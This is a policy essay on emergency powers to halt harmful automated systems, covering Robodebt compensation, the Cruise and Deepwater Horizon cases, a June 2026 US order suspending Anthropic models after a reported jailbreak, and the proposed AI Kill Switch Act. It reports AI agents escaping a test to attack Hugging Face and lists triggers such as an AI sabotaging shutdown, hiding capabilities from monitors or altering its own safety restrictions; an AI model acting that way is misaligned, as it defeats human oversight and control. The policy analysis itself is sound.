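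After Robodebt stopped, the government had to correct 433,000 people's debts. It first had to separate people whose debts were based on averages from those who had received the same letter, submitted payslips, and turned out to owe money on accurate figures. The two sides in the class action did not understand these groups until about June 2020, seven months after the scheme ended. The government then sorted the people itself, the accounting firm KPMG checked the results, and Gordon Legal could dispute them on the recipients' behalf. Of about 648,000 people in the class action, about 202,000 received nothing from the 2021 settlement, mostly because their debts were based on accurate figures.

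Somebody also has to bear the burden of proof. Under Robodebt it fell on recipients, who had to disprove their debts. In 2020 the government reversed this when it cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging and refunded what it had collected. Some of the people refunded had probably received too much in benefits, as the government argued in court. But if a caseworker needed two hours to check each of the 381,000 people who had paid, the checks would have taken 762,000 hours, or about 450 people working for a year. Officials would also probably have made more mistakes, because they would have relied on the same old payslips.

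Once the government decided to repay people automatically, it did so quickly. Refunds began on 27 July 2020, and by the time the parties settled in mid-November, the government had returned A$707.9 million of the A$751 million, or 94%. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. The government calculated each person's share from the amount it had taken and how long it had kept the money, so nobody had to prove a loss. However, it could pay only people whose current bank details or preferred payment destination it knew.

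Repayment with interest does not compensate people for what happened while they were without the money. Some went hungry or became ill, and the Federal Court of Australia refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. A second settlement, which Justice Jonathan Beach approved on 23 June 2026, provides another A$475 million for such harm.

| Who claims | Payment | What they must prove |
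|---|---|---|
| People from whom the government took money they did not owe | A$1,750 | Nothing further |
| Most others who received an unlawful debt | A$1,000 | That the debt caused them some loss or distress that the scheme covers |
| Anyone in either group who wants an individual assessment | Depends on the loss, with a limit of A$50,000 for psychiatric illness | The loss and its cause |
| People close to someone who died | Individual assessment only | That the debt contributed to the death and that they became mentally ill as a result |

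The fixed payments suit people who no longer have records. One objector pointed out that victims in severe hardship often could not afford to see a doctor, so they have no medical evidence. A fixed sum doesn't require that evidence, but it pays the same to somebody who was briefly annoyed and somebody who missed meals for a month. Letting people choose between a fixed sum and an individual assessment is a sensible compromise, though those with the worst losses have to wait longest. The administrator expects to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

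This time people also had to register. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* describes notices sent by post, email, text message and online account. About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS, equivalent to 29% of those who had received unlawful debts. Some of the rest may not have wanted to revisit the matter, but others probably missed the notice or distrusted another official message about Robodebt.

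Compensation can cause further harm if it counts as income and reduces the recipient's benefits. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* promises changes in the law to prevent this. An agency planning a mass correction should settle such questions before it sends any payments.

### Does slowness buy accuracy?

Slow proceedings give both sides time to present evidence and protect companies from a halt based on a rumour or a political grudge. Early decisions can also be wrong. For example, the interim order in the LinkedIn dispute favoured the company that eventually lost.

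A hasty halt can also do serious harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended all deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then replaced its order with another to the same effect. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs, although the oil spill must have caused some of those losses. The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 was also fast, and it ended up cutting off every customer.

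In Robodebt, five more years of investigation and litigation after the first settlement gave a more accurate account of blame and a better result for the victims. When Justice Murphy approved that settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a much more serious claim, that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their power, and led to the additional A$475 million.

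None of that work required the scheme to keep running. Whether averaging was lawful was a far simpler question than who knew what, and the tribunal had answered it by March 2017. Some of the supposed overpayments dated from 2010, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, so pausing collection for a few months would also have done the government little harm.

Regulators can halt a system before they finish investigating, as they have in aviation and with driverless cars. The US aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. In the Cruise case, waiting ten days for the full video probably improved the decision, because the first version left out the most important fact. But the DMV then took another 11 days, during which Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road. It could have suspended the permits when the full video arrived and used those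 days to hear Cruise's side.

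## Making legal orders take effect sooner without inviting misuse

California's DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise, while on 12 June 2026 the US government halted two of Anthropic's AI models in an afternoon and heard most of the company's objections afterwards. But the government's order was aimed at foreign users and cut off everyone, and from the first day the government and Anthropic disagreed about the evidence.

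### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5, was available only to selected companies. At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials told Anthropic to withdraw both models, citing a national security threat. The company had 90 minutes to comply before the government imposed licensing restrictions, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), which relays an Axios report. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter took effect immediately and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

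Lutnick said he acted because of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone within hours.

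Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood that somebody had shown officials a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The full statement, reprinted in Davison's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), adds that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

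The government's side comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and so had little reason to exaggerate. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after the company refused. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, the government had a good reason not to describe it in public, though it could have described it to the company.

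A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. That is compatible with Sacks's account, because somebody can find a new jailbreak after a model passes its tests. It is harder to explain why the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Earlier in the year, it had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This history doesn't prove the order was retaliation, but outsiders could not check whether the government was treating Anthropic like other companies, because it had published no standard for such orders. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require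 them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Was it lawful?

Lutnick was the first to use export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence and does not require the usual public consultation. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights would probably count as an export, but an ordinary user sends questions and receives answers without seeing the weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, but the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States excludes the version of a program that runs on a computer,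 even though people can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Lutnick also relied on a provision about military intelligence users from a list of countries, yet applied it to foreigners from every country. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

A court had little time to rule on the controls. Legion LegalTech, a technology startup, sued about ten days after the letter, as Lawfare reported, and the department lifted the controls about a week later. Such challenges are also harder to win because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so challengers mainly have to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

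The government authorised a first redeployment of Mythos 5 a few days before it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July with a new filter against the jailbreak. RANE (2026) notes that Fable 5 would pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

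That arrangement suggests a narrower order, which officials could miss if they consider only which people must lose access. Training the filter took time, but Anthropic might have been able to send every coding request to the older model on the first evening. Programmers would have had a weaker tool for 19 days, but everyone else could have kept using the newer model.

### What the pending proposals would allow

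U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would create a power specifically for halting AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that California Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 of 18 September asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not itself require one. The experts' recommendations came out on 18 November.

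| | Commerce order of June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A listed kind of incident has occurred | An emergency |
| Who orders | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | The state |
| What they can order | No export or foreign access without a licence | Anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown | Immediate shutdown |
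| Review | Courts, on limited grounds | The same department, and a federal appeals court | For legislation to settle |
| Status in early December 2026 | Lifted on 30 June | Introduced, not passed | Not yet law |

The House bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI models whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the whole model down. The homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and could then order a proportionate response to any of four kinds of incident:

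- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

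The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn affected users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then have to verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means, which is an improvement on the EU AI Act. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

The trigger is narrower than the bill's title suggests, because an incident must already have happened and tests don't count. A demonstration of a jailbreak is a test, so the bill would probably not have authorised the June order, though the commerce secretary could still have used export law, which the bill doesn't change. The bill might not cover even the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents began in a test and then escaped from it, and a company could argue that a model with no outside customers falls outside the bill's definitions.

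The bill would do little about slow harm. If each wrongful refusal of housing support causes $10,000 of economic damage, the payslip fault, at 200 refusals a working day, would take 50 working days to cause $100 million of damage. Even then, the secretary could not give the benefits agency an order, because the agency does not sell AI. The order would have to go to the developer, which can withdraw the model but knows nothing about payslips.

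As of early December 2026 the bill had not passed, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as in committee. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Feldgoise and colleagues also link to recent proposals to require kill switches, including a Senate bill, S. 5417, and legislation from Representative Thomas Kean.

Besides the shutdown power, California's plan would require independent testing during both training and deployment, and let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Legislators would have to define an emergency, choose the official who declares it, provide an appeal and decide how orders apply outside California. A company can estimate where its users are more easily than it can check their nationality, but a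 shutdown limited to California would not stop a dangerous agent in Nevada from attacking a hospital in Los Angeles. An effective state order would probably have to cover the whole country, and other states might object.

### Doing the work before the emergency

A new power shortens only part of the delay. Suppose a regulator supervises the benefits agency, which wrongly refuses 200 people each working day because of the payslip fault. The table compares a regulator that has prepared with one that has not.

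| Step | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the fault | 10 working days, from complaints | 1 working day, from figures the agency must send |
| Deciding whether the law allows a halt | 5 working days | No time, because the agency has already agreed to a trigger |
| Finding the firm that can make the cut | 2 working days | 1 hour |
| Issuing the order and carrying it out | 3 working days | 1 hour |
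| Total | 20 working days | 1.25 working days |
| Wrongful refusals | 4,000 | 250 |

The durations are invented, but in any similar case most of the time saved would come from the first two steps, which don't need faster software.

The agreed trigger belongs in a licence or contract. It might require the agency to hold all refusal letters whenever refusals pass 20% of a day's claims, until the regulator has checked a sample. The parties can then argue about the threshold before anyone is losing money. Somebody outside the company should be able to check the figure, and the contract should specify how the hold ends. California's DMV had a similar advantage with driverless cars, because Cruise had accepted the state's permit rules in order to operate. Most AI services in the United States need no licence, so contracts are the practical route, and a government department can insist on such terms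 when it buys a service.

Triggers set in advance work only for faults that somebody foresaw. Nobody would have written one for agents that communicated through a store of software components, for example. Authorities therefore also need a general emergency power, with tighter safeguards because the conditions for using it are vaguer.

An interruption plan deals with the third step. In it, the agency, the contractor, the model's developer and the cloud company each commit to what they will cut off for each kind of fault. Of the questions that Feldgoise and colleagues list for anyone ordering a shutdown, only the one about the incident's source has to wait until an incident happens. The firms can settle most of the others in an afternoon, if the plan binds all of them. If the cloud company hasn't signed, its lawyers may want a court order before it interferes with a customer's server.

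A plan would also expose orders that nobody can carry out. If Commerce officials had rehearsed an order against foreign users with Anthropic, they would have learned that it meant a global shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies to evaluate whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls would make the next order of this kind narrower. But companies would have to collect identity documents from a huge number of people, and a foreign spy could still borrow an American's account, so blocking the dangerous function looks better.

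Each firm needs a contact who answers at any hour and can act without calling a meeting. If each contact is reachable 90% of the time, adding a second contact at each of four firms raises the chance of reaching all four from 66% to 96% (0.99<sup>4</sup>), as long as the two contacts are not usually away together.

The order should arrive in a standard digital form that the recipient can verify, with signature checks like those on an internal halt signal. Compulsory fields for the system, the function, the reason and the expiry time would prevent an official from sending an order without them. The recipient's software can carry out a small, temporary restriction automatically. Before a whole model is shut down, a person should first ring the authority on a known number, because a few minutes' delay matters less than shutting down a model on a false order.

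### Deadlines that start without a judge

Statutes can also set deadlines. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours from a victim's valid request to remove an intimate image published without consent, whether it is real or made with AI. The victim must sign the request, identify the image, state in good faith that they did not consent and give their contact details, but they don't have to go to court.

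This works for one image because the victim can recognise the wrong immediately and removing the image does little harm to other people. It is far too slow for the system that makes the images, because at the upper estimate of 6,700 an hour, Grok would have produced about 320,000 more in 48 hours. A generator needs a deadline in hours for switching off the harmful function, and then a longer one for finding and removing the images already made.

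Under a short deadline, a platform that can delete an image in seconds but needs an hour to investigate will often delete first, even when the request is false. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, and provides no procedure for the person who posted an image to object. That may be acceptable for intimate pictures. For AI systems, the same approach would let a company suspend a competitor's product by submitting a form, so a request from a private person should trigger a fast decision by an authority instead of an automatic halt.

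The authority also needs a deadline for deciding whether to issue an order. H.R. 9917 requires companies to carry out certain steps "as soon as practicable" after an order but sets no such deadline for the secretary. It also gives companies 15 days to report an incident, so the secretary might hear of a runaway agent two weeks after the company did.

### The Gulf drilling moratorium and the limits of review

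A court can block an emergency order that is too broad, as happened with the six-month suspension of deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The Interior Department imposed it at 33 sites in the Gulf of Mexico on 28 May 2010, about five weeks after the blowout. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied the rigs, sued, and on 22 June a federal judge blocked the suspension because it treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed.

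Twenty-five days is quick for a court, but Hornbeck gained little from it. The department issued a new suspension on 12 July with a fuller explanation, and lifted it on 12 October. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2012 because the new suspension had not broken the terms of the court's order. Although they had won, companies that depended on drilling had spent most of the summer without work.

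The judge's reasoning applies only partly to AI. Oil rigs differ in design, equipment and crew, but copies of a model are identical, as the MCAS software was on every 737 MAX, so a jailbreak that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. However, customers connect those copies to different tools. A weakness that lets an agent send money is dangerous at a bank but irrelevant at a school that uses the model to write lesson plans. An authority can reasonably assume that every copy has the fault, but it should still have to explain why the fault makes every use dangerous.

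### Limiting the damage of a bad order

Limiting an order's scope is the most useful safeguard because it reduces the harm of a mistaken order even before anyone reviews it. Written reasons make that review possible. If publishing the full reasons would help attackers, the authority can give them privately to the company and a judge and publish a summary.

A short expiry matters because evidence changes. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous fault, and a week's investigation would find a real fault nine times in ten. If they investigate and find nothing, the chance falls to

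(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

If a halt is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, only the first week was justified. An order without an end date tends to continue anyway, because an official has to decide to lift it and could later regret doing so. Under a seven-day limit, the Commerce Department would have had to renew its June order on the 19th and the 26th and show each time what it had learned. The authority could still respond to a real danger, since it can renew the order as often as the evidence supports it.

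H.R. 9917 has no expiry clause. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider, and the secretary has five days to answer. The order stays in force throughout. If the secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as refused, so a company could wait a week without getting a reply. It may also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

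It would be better for a judge to review the order within two or three days. The judge would decide only whether the authority had real evidence and whether a narrower restriction would have worked, not whether the model was safe. It makes sense to keep the order in force until that review, because a company could otherwise keep a dangerous system running just by filing a petition.

Compensation is the hardest safeguard to design. English courts normally require a claimant to promise to cover losses, but H.R. 9917 has no similar requirement. If a mistaken shutdown cost a million business customers $100 each, compensation would total $100 million, and a regulator that had to pay it from its own budget would probably never order a halt. The money should come from general public funds and cover only direct losses, and only when a court finds that the authority had no reasonable basis for the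 order. An official who made a sensible decision on evidence that later proved wrong would then have no reason to hesitate next time.

### The dispute over government halt powers

Supporters of the bill point to the events of July. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu calls it "imperative" that the government have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) adds that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. Supporters have a good argument that a company should not be the only judge of whether its own product is too dangerous to run. But the July case is weaker support for the bill itself, because nobody knew until 20 July whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the secretary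 would not have known whom to order.

Critics worry first about abuse. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier and Klaassen warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Rozenshtein makes a similar complaint about the June order and wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if Washington is going to switch models on and off. These objections are compatible with halt powers, and Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for third-party assessment and protection against political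 favouritism.

Requiring a published trigger, written reasons and an outside technical assessment would address most of this objection. Under those requirements, the government would have had to explain in June why Fable 5 was more dangerous than GPT-5.5. A determined administration could still issue a second order after losing in court, as the Interior Department did in 2010. Making orders expire quickly and requiring the government to pay compensation would at least make repeated orders more expensive.

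A separate concern is speech. People use chatbots to read, write and ask about politics, and a government with the power to switch one off could do so because it dislikes the answers. China's rules already let regulators suspend a service over illegal content. In the United States, Legion LegalTech has argued that Fable's answers are informational materials, a category that US sanctions law protects. The best protection is to keep orders narrow, so that an order to stop a model from writing attack software doesn't also cut off its political answers, as an order against the whole model would. A prompt hearing also matters, because restoring a chatbot a month after an election is too late for people who wanted to use it before voting.

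The June order also favoured Anthropic's competitors, whose models stayed online. Treating models with similar abilities alike would remove much of that advantage, and a short expiry would limit how many customers switched to a rival. The House bill's $500 million revenue threshold would exempt smaller firms, including any with a dangerous model, unless the department changed the definition.

Foreign customers are harder to reassure. *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026), written in India, describes businesses around the world losing overnight a model they had built their work on, and concludes that countries need their own AI. American courts and compensation would do little for a hospital in Mumbai. Advance notice, a tested fallback and an order that affected only users of the dangerous function would help it more.

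The last objection is that the switch may not work. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes supporters as inspired by science fiction, such as a rogue AI that locks its controllers out of its own servers. A switch that an AI system can disable is useless, and one that outsiders can operate remotely is a target for attackers. The House bill partly avoids the risk of attack because the company keeps the controls and the government can only order their use. Legal safeguards don't help keep an AI system from disabling the switch, which depends on engineering and drills. If thousands of people have downloaded a model, an order to its developer would also leave their copies running.
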